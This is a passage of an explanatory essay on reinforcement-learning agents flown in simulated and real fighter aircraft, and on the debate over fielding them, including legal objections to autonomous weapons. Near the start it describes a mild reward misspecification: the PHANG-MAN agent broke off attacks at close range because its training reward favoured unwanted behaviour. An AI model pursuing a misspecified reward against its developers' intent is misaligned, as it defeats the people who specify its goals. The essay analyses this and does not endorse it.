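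Once the three lower policies had learned enough, the team froze them and trained the selector. Its reward resembled the official damage rule, with a smaller, steadier reward for pointing towards the opponent. Freezing the lower policies kept them from changing while the selector learned to use them, and let the team replace one without rebuilding the rest.

The selector chose a policy ten times a second based on the state of the fight, and that policy sent five commands to the controls before the next choice. A full 300-second fight allowed 3,000 choices and 15,000 commands. For the policies, with γ at 0.99 and 50 steps a second, a reward two seconds away counted for about 37% as much as an immediate one. For the selector, which took only ten steps a second, the same discount applied to a reward ten seconds away.

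The selector learned to use a different mix of policies against each opponent. It did at least as well as the best single policy against any one opponent, and much better than any single policy across several opponents.

The team tested 13 versions, each in 100 fights against each of three opponents. The first version won 157 fights and lost 105, while the version entered in the final won 191 and lost 57. The opponents were Lockheed Martin's own first version of PHANG-MAN and the two shooter policies flying alone. The team chose them because they resembled earlier versions of rival agents. Heron's final agent was more aggressive and more accurate, and PHANG-MAN lost to it 16–4 despite its record against the test opponents.

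Pope and colleagues attribute this defeat to how PHANG-MAN behaved at close range. It scored 7% more hits than Heron's agent, but from farther away, so each did less damage. Inside about 800 feet it tended to stop attacking and prepare for the next pass, while Heron's agent kept attacking. Under the scoring rule, the last 300 feet before the 500-foot limit make up 12% of the distance in a perfect head-on pass but 23% of the damage. If both agents aimed perfectly at a closing speed of 1,250 feet per second, PHANG-MAN would do 0.77 damage before breaking off, and Heron's agent would do 1.0 and win with 0.23 of its health left. This idealised pass matches most of the fights, which Heron's agent won at the first exchange with very little health remaining.

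The team suspected that the cause was its decision to multiply both aircraft's health by ten during training. No single pass could then end a fight, so agents benefited from setting up the next one. The team had also left out any reward for finishing off a damaged opponent. These choices are a mild case of reward misspecification, in which the reward function gives high scores to behaviour the user does not want. The team lost the tournament as a result, and the flaw came to light only because a rival happened to exploit it. Lockheed Martin planned to add imperfect information and other aircraft types to the simulator before trying its agents on real aircraft.

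### The X-62A flights

ACE's first full-size aircraft was the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Its flight controls can imitate those of almost any other aircraft, and engineers had given them a separate space from which an agent could send commands. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* dates the first flights with learning agents to December 2022, a little over two years after the AlphaDogfight final.

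The X-62A had made 21 test flights for ACE by September 2023. The team reprogrammed the agents almost daily and changed over 100,000 lines of code. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, presents these changes as a measure of progress, and they show how quickly the team could correct an agent between flights. But because the flights tested many versions, they give much less evidence about any one version than 21 flights of a fixed agent would.

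In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, then moved on to attacks and finally to nose-to-nose passes in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes these as the first flights in which AI flew an F-16 against a human-piloted one within visual range. Safety pilots on board could switch the agent off, but Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights. An official in a DARPA video said that the agents had broken none of the training rules, which set the safety and ethical limits for such flights.

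The tests are good evidence that a learned agent could control a real fighter close to another crewed aircraft, in planned flights with a safety pilot and protective software. They provide little evidence of how well the agent fought, because neither DARPA nor the Air Force published a win rate. Their announcements also did not explain how the agent got the F-16's position. If the F-16 sent its exact position by radio, the agent would have kept one of the main advantages it had in the simulator.

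The flights also couldn't repeat the tactic that had won the AlphaDogfight Trials. The real aircraft came no closer than 2,000 feet, and under the trials' scoring rule, 84% of the damage in a perfect head-on pass comes inside that distance. A minimum distance is a sensible precaution when people are on board both aircraft, but it excludes the part of the fight in which Heron's agent had the greatest advantage.

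The only figure for success came from a seller, Shield AI, which had bought Heron Systems in 2021. The company told The War Zone that its fighter agent won 99.9% of engagements, but its co-founder did not say who the opponents were or whether any engagements took place in the air. The figure therefore can't substitute for the results missing from the official accounts.

DARPA and the test pilots said winning dogfights had never been the main aim. Bill Gray, chief test pilot at the Air Force's Test Pilot School, called dogfighting the problem they had to solve to start testing such agents in the air. The flights succeeded by that standard, and testing continued in 2024.

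### Centaur and the Gripen E

Saab, the Swedish manufacturer of the Gripen fighter, instead focused its Project Beyond on combat beyond visual range, where pilots depend on sensors and missiles and don't need to aim a gun to within a degree. Each side has to decide when to approach, when to fire and when to turn away from an incoming missile, often with incomplete information about the other.

The agent, Centaur, came from the German company Helsing, and the Swedish Defence Materiel Administration (FMV) paid for the project. Peter Nilsson, who heads advanced programmes at Saab, lists two goals in *AI on wings*, a set of slides from October 2025. The main goal was to develop an agent and fly it in an ordinary production Gripen E in under six months, without special computers. The second was to find out whether the agent could beat a human "for real". The slides are the manufacturer's account,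 but they are more candid than the press releases.

Each week, Helsing trained a new version of Centaur for three or four days, running many simulations at once. Each version gained about 30 years of virtual flying, roughly 3,000 times faster than real time. Saab then tried the new version in its Gripen simulators and told Helsing what had gone wrong. In the main scenario, two aircraft armed with missiles fought each other inside a fixed area, each supported by a radar aircraft outside it.

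The project began on 1 January 2025, and Centaur first flew on 28 May. Jennings reports in *Saab, Helsing progress Project Beyond to equip Gripen E with AI* that Saab wanted to avoid the usual development cycles, which can take years or decades. Less than five months is fast by that standard, although Helsing had been developing Centaur since 2023. The Gripen's software also made integration easier because it separates mission programs from those that keep the aircraft flying.

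Helsing (2025) reports that the flights took place over the Baltic Sea on 28 May and 3 June. Once the pilot switched it on, Centaur controlled the aircraft using data from the Gripen's sensors. A safety pilot could take back control at any time. Saab (2025) reports three flights and notes that Centaur cued the pilot to fire, so a person kept the final action. The opponent was an older Gripen D flown by a human pilot (Felstead, 2025).

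The team varied the starting distances, speeds and angles. Saab says it also cut off Centaur's data from command and control to see how well the agent coped without it. These conditions were harder than those the AlphaDogfight agents faced, because Centaur had to work from real sensors and could lose some of its information. But no real missiles were fired, so any score depended on a judgement about whether the shots would have hit.

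Under "Who won?", Nilsson's slides give the result as "50/50…in May". This is the only published result of a learned agent against a human pilot in any of these flight programmes. It is much less impressive than 5–0 but may be more informative, because Centaur was flying a real aircraft without being given perfect information, and it did about as well as a trained pilot. But the slides don't give the number of engagements. If there were only a handful, an agent clearly better or clearly worse than its opponent could also have got an even score.

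Helsing described Centaur as having "human-level capabilities", which fits an even score but is a broader claim than a few flights against one opponent can support. In the slides, Nilsson also speculates about how Centaur would do after another 150 years of virtual training, but gives no answer. The same slides describe the Gripen E as "fully certified", which refers to the aircraft, not Centaur. Centaur's last stage before take-off was testing and a permit to fly, which allowed a supervised trial but did not certify the agent for routine use.

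### Standard F-16s

The X-62A is the only aircraft of its kind, so it can't test several agents flying together. The US Air Force and DARPA therefore started a second programme, VENOM (Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model), to convert six ordinary F-16s. DARPA (2026) announced on 16 July 2026 that an AI agent was flying one of them in tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The pilot on board can hand control to the agent and take it back with a switch. The conversion kit connects the agent to the flight controls and sensors without changing the aircraft's core software.

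This was more a success for the kit than for the agent, because it showed that engineers could connect a learned agent to a standard fighter. That matters because an air force can't build a fleet around one experimental jet. In its announcement, DARPA did not mention an opponent, a combat task or a score, or say how the agent compared with those on the X-62A.

The converted aircraft are for DARPA's next programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), which moves from dogfights to combat beyond visual range with several aircraft on each side. AIR is meant to let one human pilot direct a team of uncrewed aircraft, including the Air Force's planned Collaborative Combat Aircraft. In this kind of combat, an agent has to coordinate with other aircraft as well as outfly an opponent, and its information is less certain. DARPA had been flying such agents for more than three years when James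 Valpiani, who was then running AIR, said in the same announcement that "many hard questions remain concerning the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI".

### Saab's own agents

In the autumn of 2026, Saab revealed that it had also built agents without Helsing. Sällström (2026), in *Saab har låtit egna AI-agenter flyga Gripen*, quotes Nilsson as saying that the company had flown these agents too. In the test flights, an agent controlled a Gripen E in combat scenarios beyond visual range. Saab wants such agents to help pilots with tactical decisions or to control uncrewed aircraft that fly with crewed ones.

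AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026) adds that the tests had been going on for about two years. The tasks included assessing an area, keeping an enemy out of it and judging the damage after an attack. About two years of testing would mean that Saab's agents flew before Centaur, whose May 2025 flight Nilsson had presented as a world first. Both claims can be true, because Nilsson's claim was about a certified production aircraft, while AIN describes the aircraft that carried Saab's agents as an early development Gripen.

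Saab has also gained far more computing power for training at a new facility in Linköping, which it partly owns. It can now simulate a one-hour test flight a billion times in the time that 1,200 simulations used to take. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, compared with the 30 years behind each weekly version of Centaur. This should let Saab retrain its agents much faster, but any improvement in the air depends on how closely the simulated flights resemble real ones. The company is also developing large language models and plans to combine them with RL agents, so that one system can handle both a single task and the wider situation.

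At a briefing on 30 October 2026, Nilsson said that Saab's agents were ready for operational deployment. He said the only constraint was the ability of FMV and the Swedish air force to absorb them, which might take "months, or single digits of years". This is the strongest claim of readiness in the sequence, and it comes from the company selling the product. AIN reports no score against human pilots, no number of flights and no record of how often a safety pilot took over, all of which a customer would need in order to check the claim.

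The timetable is also looser than it sounds. Shephard's *Saab’s flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems* reports that Saab expected "operational testing or use" within months. In operational testing, the air force would still be finding out whether the agents work for its own pilots, before those pilots relied on them in operational use.

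## The case for fielding learning agents early

Officials at DARPA and the US Air Force, who fund learned agents, want them in service soon, as do companies that sell them, such as Saab, Helsing and Shield AI. In the United States, the argument now centres on Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets that will carry missiles, fly alongside crewed fighters and take general instructions from the fighters' pilots.

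Supporters argue that machines decide faster than people, handle situations nobody wrote rules for, keep working when an enemy jams communications, let a few pilots direct many aircraft, and keep people out of danger. They add that rivals are building such agents too. Most of these arguments support automation in general. Only the ability to handle situations nobody wrote rules for is, on its own, a reason to prefer a learned policy to written rules.

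### The military reasons

Reaction speed matters most at close range. If the aircraft in the X-62A's nose-to-nose passes had a combined speed of 1,200 miles per hour, the gap between them shrank by 440 feet in the quarter of a second that a person typically takes to react. Bradley (2026), a former F-16 pilot who now manages air-combat accounts at Shield AI, argues in *Beyond the Airframe* that teams of crewed and uncrewed aircraft can overwhelm an enemy partly by acting faster. His premise is weaker beyond visual range. At the same combined speed, two aircraft 40 miles apart take two minutes to meet, although a missile leaves less time. A fast response also doesn't have to be learned. Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that use written rules to track and fire at incoming missiles automatically.

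One argument for learning agents is that nobody can write rules for everything a pilot might face. Daniela Rus of MIT, an academic partner in DARPA's ACE programme, told the agency that written rules work well under the right conditions, but that machine learning does better where conditions change too much for clear rules, according to The War Zone. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a fight can combine in more than a million ways. Somebody has to foresee those combinations to write rules for them, even though one good rule can cover many.

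Anduril, which makes one of the CCAs, ran into this problem at a demonstration in 2024. Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Evolves From Military Platforms To Missions* describes four drones patrolling a test site in Texas when an operator added a simulated Chinese fighter to their shared picture. The operator ordered an intercept, and one drone left to carry it out while the other three closed the gap. The drone "shot down" the intruder after a person gave permission. Journalists then asked what would happen if the drones lost contact with one another, or if the intruder shot first. Anduril replied that engineers would have to develop software for each possibility.

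Collins Aerospace (2024), another supplier of CCA software, gave a similar account when it applied for an industry award. Fighter pilots tended to answer questions about tactics with "it depends", and behaviours built for one use rarely suited another. But Collins also got much faster, going from about 12 months to handle one mission in the first phase of its programme to under nine months to handle two in the last. To the extent that engineers designed these behaviours by hand, the improvement weakens the case for learning. Helsing's weekly retraining of Centaur was faster still, although mainly for one scenario.

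Supporters also point to jamming, which can cut an aircraft's link to its operator and force it to make decisions on board. Brandon Tseng, Shield AI's co-founder, told The War Zone that the company's technology lets aircraft carry out missions with "no remote pilot, no communications, and no GPS". The US Navy has taken a step in this direction with Shield AI. NAVAIR (2026), the Navy's aviation command, reports that an autonomous BQM-177A flew a mission beyond its remote operator's visual range, though an aircraft can be out of sight without being out of contact. However, a cruise missile already makes decisions on board using a stored route and written rules. It is easy to specify in advance how an aircraft should fly home, but much harder to specify how it should keep fighting an opponent who manoeuvres, so the argument from jamming supports learning only when combined with the argument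 from variety.

It is also hard to reconcile with the promise that a person will approve every shot. Aerospace America's *Air Force pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from concept to combat readiness* (2026) reports that Major Trent McMullen, a test squadron officer at Eglin, said at a panel that his team makes agents request permission before a simulated shot. An agent without a link can't request permission, so it has to hold fire, act on permission given before the situation changed, or shoot without approval. Holding fire is the cautious choice, but it removes much of the reason for keeping the aircraft in the fight.

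Air Force leaders often cite the need for more aircraft. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Borger of Air Combat Command told the same panel that rivals are producing more aircraft and weapons, and that CCAs should help the United States "claw back" its advantage. Each costs at most about a third as much as an F-35, or roughly $30 million, according to Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees fighter purchases (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*). The Mitchell Institute's *Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2022) applies the argument to a war with China, in which the Air Force could more easily bear the loss of these aircraft.

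This argument depends on one pilot being able to direct several uncrewed aircraft while flying another. In its slides *Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, the U.S. Air Force describes the uncrewed aircraft as "battle managed" rather than flown. A pilot might tell two of them to patrol an area and leave the flying to the software. That requires a lot of automation, but any reliable kind would do. The Mitchell Institute warns that the aircraft's value in combat will depend primarily on how well they work with people. A better tactical policy would add little if the pilot couldn't follow what the aircraft were doing.

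Uncrewed aircraft also put fewer people at risk, both in training and in war. DARPA's video about the X-62A included figures on accidents and deaths in dogfight practice between 2000 and 2016. These risks are a good reason to take the pilot out of the aircraft, but remote control also does that.

Javorsek (2021) makes the argument from rivalry most bluntly in *Air Combat Simulation and Training*, slides from his time as a DARPA programme manager. He lists as "not debatable" the claim that pilots without AI assistance will lose to an adversary who has it. He reasons that the AlphaDogfight teams built agents that could beat an expert pilot within months, without the largest technology companies or a technical breakthrough. If it was that easy, other countries can do it too, and The War Zone notes reports that China's military is working on similar projects. But the AlphaDogfight agents had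 perfect information when they won, and Centaur managed only an even score in a real aircraft. Javorsek's claim is also about AI assistance, which could mean a display that helps a human pilot choose.

These reasons are stronger in combination. Remote control keeps pilots safe, but it fails under jamming and ties up an operator for each aircraft. Written rules still work under jamming, but they may not cover what to do when an opponent tries something new. An air force that wants many uncrewed aircraft to fight a thinking enemy, often out of contact, therefore has reason to want learned policies if they handle surprises better than rules do. The tests at Eglin could help settle whether they do. McMullen's team flew agents ranging from scripted ones to deep RL in one-against-one intercepts beyond visual range, but Aerospace America reports no scores.

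### Cyber defence, power grids and intensive care

Similar arguments apply outside the armed forces, though not all of them transfer equally well.

In cyber defence, an agent might decide whether to keep watching an office computer that is behaving suspiciously, disconnect it, or wipe it and restore a backup. Disconnecting it too early stops somebody's work, while waiting may let an intruder reach the rest of the network. Speed is a stronger reason to use an agent here than in long-range air combat, because an automated attacker can work through the night on many networks at once. Written rules can block a known attack, but learning is better suited to the variety created by an intruder who changes methods after each block. Most published agents of this kind have defended only simulated networks.

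When a transmission line in a power grid fails, its power shifts to other lines, which may overload and disconnect within minutes. Operators can sometimes relieve them by changing how lines connect inside substations. A substation with six connections and two internal conductors has 32 distinct arrangements, so ten such substations have about 10¹⁵ combinations. Many are unusable, but nobody can check them all in the time available. A learned policy could suggest a few promising combinations, and a conventional simulator could then test each before an operator chose one.

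The argument from speed has little force in intensive care. A doctor treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, has to choose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then adjust them as the patient responds. Too little fluid can starve the organs of blood, and too much can fill the lungs. The effects of a dose differ between patients and may take hours to appear, so this is the kind of sequential decision problem RL was designed for. Advocates hope that a policy trained on thousands of patients' records would find patterns that no single doctor has seen. But the military argument that uncrewed aircraft keep pilots out of danger doesn't carry over to medicine, because a badly chosen dose harms the patient.

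### Learning by fielding

Supporters argue that learned agents should be fielded under supervision to gather the safety evidence critics say they lack, because testing alone can't complete it. Simulators and test ranges leave things out, so some failures appear only in real use. A supervisor can catch many of them, and they do less damage while few units depend on the system.

Javorsek proposed maturing agents with "existing methods designed for humans". An air force can't prove a trainee pilot's competence by examining the pilot's brain, so instructors watch the trainee succeed at harder and harder tasks. DARPA's staged plan for ACE follows the same pattern, and Javorsek's slides add a jet trainer between the small drones and the F-16.

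The CCA programme has adopted much of this approach. In *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen*, Cantwell (2026) reports on a panel of three officers who run parts of the programme. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, whose experimental unit works out how to use the aircraft, compared their tactical software to a student pilot who has to hold position and avoid traffic before attempting tactics. Helfrich said that the Air Force would first field a basic version and then improve it using operators' feedback. Pilots' behaviour in early trials gives some support to this plan. At first they wanted as much information and control as possible, but they grew more confident with repeated practice, especially in simulators, and asked for less. That confidence is useful only if the software is reliable enough to justify it.

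*Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* says that operators' feedback and combat performance will help determine what the U.S. Air Force pays for software licences, so sellers have a reason to keep improving their products after delivery.

In April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off on a test flight in California. Flights of the type resumed about six weeks later with a software fix. Supporters of early fielding see this as roughly how early failures should go, since nobody was on board and the aircraft was relatively cheap. The timing of the crash suggests a fault in the software that keeps the aircraft flying rather than in its tactics, so it is weak evidence about learned agents. Laboratory testing can also find such faults earlier. Collins reports that its test set-up revealed an undocumented mismatch in an aircraft's flight control unit that would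 have been catastrophic in the air.

Jensen wants pilots to fly, criticise the software and have an improved version the next day. This is in tension with what the officers also say, that trust comes from seeing the software do the right thing repeatedly, because many of those repetitions would involve outdated versions, as with the X-62A's frequently reprogrammed agents. Retraining a neural network can also change its behaviour in situations the engineer did not mean to affect, whereas an engineer who changes one written rule can often work out what else it affects.

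Delay can also do harm. Borger said that traditional aircraft can take 15 to 20 years to go from design to first fielding, while the CCA programme went from design to initial production in under three. If there were a 3% chance each year of a war in which these aircraft would matter, waiting five years for better evidence would mean a 14% chance of fighting that war without them. The 3% is only an illustration, but anyone who argues for waiting has to accept some risk of this kind. In intensive care or power grids, where the need arises every day, an agent that worked would save lives or prevent blackouts from its first day.

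Colonel Alec Spencer, who approves combinations of aircraft and weapons for the Air Force, said that when a unit has an urgent need, he will accept an 80% solution instead of a 99.9% one, as long as his engineers state the remaining risk clearly. He was talking about weapons clearances, where engineers can draw on decades of comparable cases. The remaining risk of a learned policy is much harder to describe.

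Starting early doesn't always save time. The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that some weapons programmes took a rapid path with immature technology, which then delayed delivery. The argument for early fielding is therefore strongest for agents that already work and mainly lack experience in use. Nilsson says this is true of Saab's agents, though so far without published results.

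### What is in service in December 2026

The most widely used military systems with learned parts are much simpler than a robot fighter pilot. Some attack drones in Ukraine use neural networks to recognise or track a target. Typically, an operator picks the target from the video, the network keeps tracking it after jamming cuts the link, and rule-based guidance software steers the drone towards it. These drones provide several of the benefits that supporters of early fielding promise, including resistance to jamming and less risk to the operator, without a policy trained by RL.

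CCAs are close to entering service. In June 2026 the Air Force awarded production contracts for two types, General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44 (the test aircraft have a Y prefix). It plans to buy more than 150 by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. In October an F-22 took tactical control of a YFQ-44A in flight (Singsit, 2026, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*). In November, Shield AI's Hivemind software flew CCAs in formation and carried out tactics against aircraft beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reported on 1 December that a YFQ-42A had launched a missile from its internal bay at a digital target.

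Two days later the Air Force confirmed that CCAs had left Nevada for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise with crewed fighters. Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*, traced two of each type to Florida, a flight of about 1,785 miles. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett of the experimental unit had said in September that the team would learn whether the radio and the "target" button worked, and would also gain less tangible things such as trust. These modest aims fit McMullen's experience at Eglin, where creating AI agents was easier than connecting them to old hardware and data links.

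It is hard to tell how much of a Collaborative Combat Aircraft's behaviour comes from learning. Its flight software keeps it airborne, and separate mission software handles tactics. Shield AI's Hivemind, Collins's Sidekick and Anduril's own mission software have all flown on the aircraft. The Air Force expects to choose a main supplier by summer 2027.

Shield AI owns the company whose learned agent won the AlphaDogfight Trials, and its Hivemind software has flown the X-62A. But in announcing its CCA contract, Shield AI (2026) described what Hivemind does without identifying any part of it as learned. Collins emphasises behaviours that its engineers designed with fighter pilots, while *Collins Collaborative Mission Autonomy is ready today*, a sales page from its parent company RTX, advertises that the software can incorporate machine learning. General Atomics flew three deep RL algorithms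 on an uncrewed jet in December 2022, and one of them steered the aircraft around threats (Unmanned Systems Technology, 2023). None of this establishes what will be in the production aircraft.

| System | Status in December 2026 | What is learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack drones with target recognition | In use in Ukraine | Perception; steering follows written rules |
| CCA flight software | Flight tests, with production aircraft on order | Undisclosed; probably conventional control software |
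| CCA mission software | Flight tests, with the main supplier not yet chosen | Undisclosed |
| CCA weapons release | Tests | Nothing; a person authorises each shot |
| XQ-58 test aircraft at Eglin | Experiments | Varies, from scripted agents to deep RL |
| X-62A and Gripen E | Supervised trials | The policy that flies the aircraft in combat manoeuvres |

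## The case for holding learning agents back

Supporters of fielding agents early argue that supervised use will supply the safety evidence that testing can't. Critics agree that evidence is missing but disagree about which kind matters most. Analysts at CSIS, a Washington think tank, want tests that resemble real operations. Verification researchers and airline pilots want grounds for predicting what an agent will do in untested situations. Researchers at RAND, which does much of its work for the Pentagon, have asked whether the armed forces could absorb such a system at all. The Red Cross and many governments object to letting agents make some decisions, however well they perform.

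### Better tests first

In CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan argue that commanders can't use existing benchmarks to judge whether AI will help in a war. Benchmarks usually supply clean data and a clear task, while a real enemy hides its intentions. They warn that without better tests, the Pentagon may build a force that "simply makes bad decisions faster".

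By one count, benchmark studies of large language models rose from 54 to 8,208 between 2022 and 2025, and only about 2% concerned defence. This is weak evidence that defence is neglected, because armed forces keep many of their tests secret and nobody knows what share would be enough.

CSIS proposes a Defense Benchmarking Suite that universities, companies and the armed forces would build together. It would include wargames with several sides and degraded communications, common scoring rules, and a repository of competing benchmarks. It would also include uplift studies, which compare how well people do the same task with and without AI.

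A similar comparison could show whether learned tactics are better than written rules. Fighter pilots could fly the same missions with uncrewed aircraft that use a learned policy and with others that follow rules. If the true success rates were 50% and 40%, the testers would need nearly 400 missions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Few air forces would fly that many to answer one question, so most of the missions would have to be simulated, and the result would depend on how realistic the simulator was.

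CSIS mainly discusses language models that advise military staff, but its broader complaint also applies to the AlphaDogfight Trials, which gave agents perfect information and counted pointing the nose at the opponent as shooting. Its complaint about static question sets doesn't apply, because the agents had to respond to a moving opponent. *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control* (Walsh, Menthe and colleagues, 2021) had already recommended choosing measures for each command process and then assessing AI systems against them.

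### Assurance first

Even a realistic test covers only the situations the testers thought of. Engineers who understand how a conventional autopilot works can often predict what it will do at a speed nobody has tried. They usually can't do this with a large neural network, so a good test record mainly supports using the network in conditions similar to those tested. It can also be hard to tell which conditions are similar, since a small change in input can produce a very different output.

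The European Cockpit Association, which represents airline pilots, says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that "black box" systems are unsuitable for aircraft, air traffic control and maintenance if people can't understand or trace how they reach decisions. It wants humans to remain "the sole decision-making authority" and AI to meet the same certification standards as any other aviation system. It also worries that an AI system may reach the limits of its intended conditions and make up an answer without alerting the user.

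One reply is Javorsek's comparison with trainee pilots, whose brains nobody examines either. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because instructors know a great deal about how people generalise. A trainee who refuses to land on a runway with a truck on it will also refuse if there is a bus, but a policy may have learned to avoid an incidental feature of the truck, such as its colour. Pilots also make different mistakes from one another, whereas 1,000 aircraft running the same policy share its flaws, so an enemy who finds one trick can use it against all of them.

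The pilots' position is easier to defend in civil aviation than in war. Airliners are already so safe that a new system could make them only slightly safer but much more dangerous, though airline pilots also have jobs to protect. An air force that expects a war may reasonably accept more risk. Even in civil aviation, the European regulator EASA has proposed a less restrictive approach, which would initially limit how safety-critical an AI system could be and stop it from learning in service.

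### An organisation that can manage the agent

In *Risk Assessment of Reinforcement Learning AI Systems*, a study for the Pentagon's research and engineering office, Bunch, Hou and colleagues (2024) examined the use of RL in command at the operational level, where a commander makes a few decisions with large consequences, such as how to divide aircraft among several fronts. They reviewed the technical problems of applying RL to broad tasks, wrote scenarios, and held a workshop to identify the challenges, their implications and possible remedies.

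They concluded that the Pentagon lacks RL specialists and has trouble keeping the ones it trains, because industry competes for them. The amount of training data an application needs grows with its size, and may exceed what the Pentagon can supply. They also expected that people's reluctance to trust opaque systems would limit RL to processes people already carry out. They found published remedies for many individual problems, but none that would address all the problems a broad military application is likely to have.

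The finding about trust weakens much of the case for using RL in command. RL is attractive because it might find plans no human staff would think of, but officers will hesitate to approve a plan they can't evaluate. Bunch and colleagues therefore recommend starting with narrow AI on smaller problems, which would carry less risk and help train broader systems later. They also want the Pentagon to recruit and keep skilled staff, gather better data, and establish what RL adds to existing technology before relying on it.

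A workshop can collect expert judgement but can't measure how likely each problem is. Although the report's subtitle is *Looking Beyond the Technology*, some of its main findings are technical, including the demand for data. The shortage of specialists is the clearest organisational risk. DARPA's X-62A team could reprogram its agents almost daily because the developers were there. An ordinary squadron would need someone to notice that an enemy had changed tactics, arrange retraining, and check that the retrained agent hadn't become worse at something else.

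Someone also has to take responsibility for the design choices. *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems*, a summary of a 2022 white paper on public policy for RL, identifies four sources of risk: how far ahead the agent looks, what earns a reward, what information the agent receives, and how it trains with other agents. In the landing example, the discount alone could determine whether the best policy crashed, and a buyer without RL specialists might never ask what discount was used.

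Civilian companies also have trouble governing autonomous agents. RAND cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies already expanding their use of AI, in which only one in five said they had a mature way to do this. The companies rated themselves, and few of their agents are likely to resemble a fighter pilot. But if well-funded companies find governance difficult, a buyer can't assume it will follow automatically once the agent works.

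### Decisions that should stay with people

The International Committee of the Red Cross objects on principle to letting a weapon choose its own targets, whether or not it uses RL. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. A landmine meets this definition, but a fighter flown by a learned policy doesn't if a person chooses each target.

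The ICRC's legal argument starts from the laws of war, which require attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid civilian harm that would be excessive for the military gain, and take precautions. The ICRC argues that these duties require human judgement about the particular situation. But a commander who activates an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. The commander therefore has to judge in advance that every strike it could make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful.

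Judging in advance whether a target can lawfully be attacked is feasible for a ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles. It is much harder for a drone searching a town for trucks, because a truck that carries shells in the morning may carry flour in the afternoon. For attacks on people, the International Committee of the Red Cross considers it difficult if not impossible, since a soldier can surrender or be wounded just before the strike.

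The ICRC also makes a legal version of the assurance argument. It says that using a weapon whose output the user can't understand, predict or explain would be "tantamount to blind firing", and the law already bans weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target. It is especially concerned about weapons that keep learning after activation. Freezing a policy before use removes that problem, but the policy may still be too opaque for its user to understand.

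The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. It does not seek to ban all autonomous weapons (ICRC, 2026), but the treaty would limit the targets, area and duration of the others and require effective human supervision. The ICRC cites the ban on blinding lasers as evidence that governments can prohibit a weapon before armies use it widely. That precedent applies better to weapons that target people than to autonomous weapons in general, because many armed forces already use some autonomous weapons.

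An agent that could reliably recognise surrender and tell civilians from soldiers would weaken much of the legal argument against autonomous weapons, but not the moral one. The ICRC holds that delegating decisions about life and death diminishes both the moral agency of the user and the dignity of the person attacked. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) quotes an ICRC expert as saying that weapons that target people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". On this view, something is wrong even if the machine picks a lawful target, because nobody considered whether that particular person should die.

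The ICRC accepts that a human always decides to launch the weapon, and the best reply starts there. A commander who sends a well-tested weapon into a defined area for an hour has made a judgement and remains accountable for it under existing law. If an agent killed fewer civilians than frightened or exhausted soldiers do, banning it would lead to more civilian deaths in order to preserve the way people decide. This is a serious objection to an absolute ban, but it needs evidence that such an agent exists. The X-62A and Gripen tests can't provide that evidence because they covered flying and air combat tactics, not whether an agent could tell a soldier from a civilian.

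For air combat, the ICRC's proposals would probably mean restrictions rather than a ban. The ICRC treats warships as military objects even though they have crews, and would presumably treat fighters the same way. But its demand for human supervision would add a legal obstacle to letting uncrewed aircraft keep fighting when jammed, because nobody could call off an attack once the aircraft had lost contact.

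### The UN talks at the end of 2026

In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric jointly called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems* quotes their description of machines targeting humans as "a moral line that we must not cross", and reports that 152 states voted in favour at the UN General Assembly after the appeal. According to an ICRC submission, the UN expert group on these weapons confirmed the same year that control over them is needed to comply with international law, though states have found it harder to agree on a treaty to enforce that principle.

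Before a conference in Geneva in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). The talks took place under a weapons convention with 128 member states, any one of which can block a decision.

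The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without settling whether it would be binding (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The chair called this a significant achievement, while campaigners called it a delay. Some observers suggested negotiating outside the convention, which would avoid the veto but could leave the main producers of these weapons outside any treaty. Three days later, Spoljaric told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control" (*ICRC president*, 2026).

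### Shared ground and disputed facts

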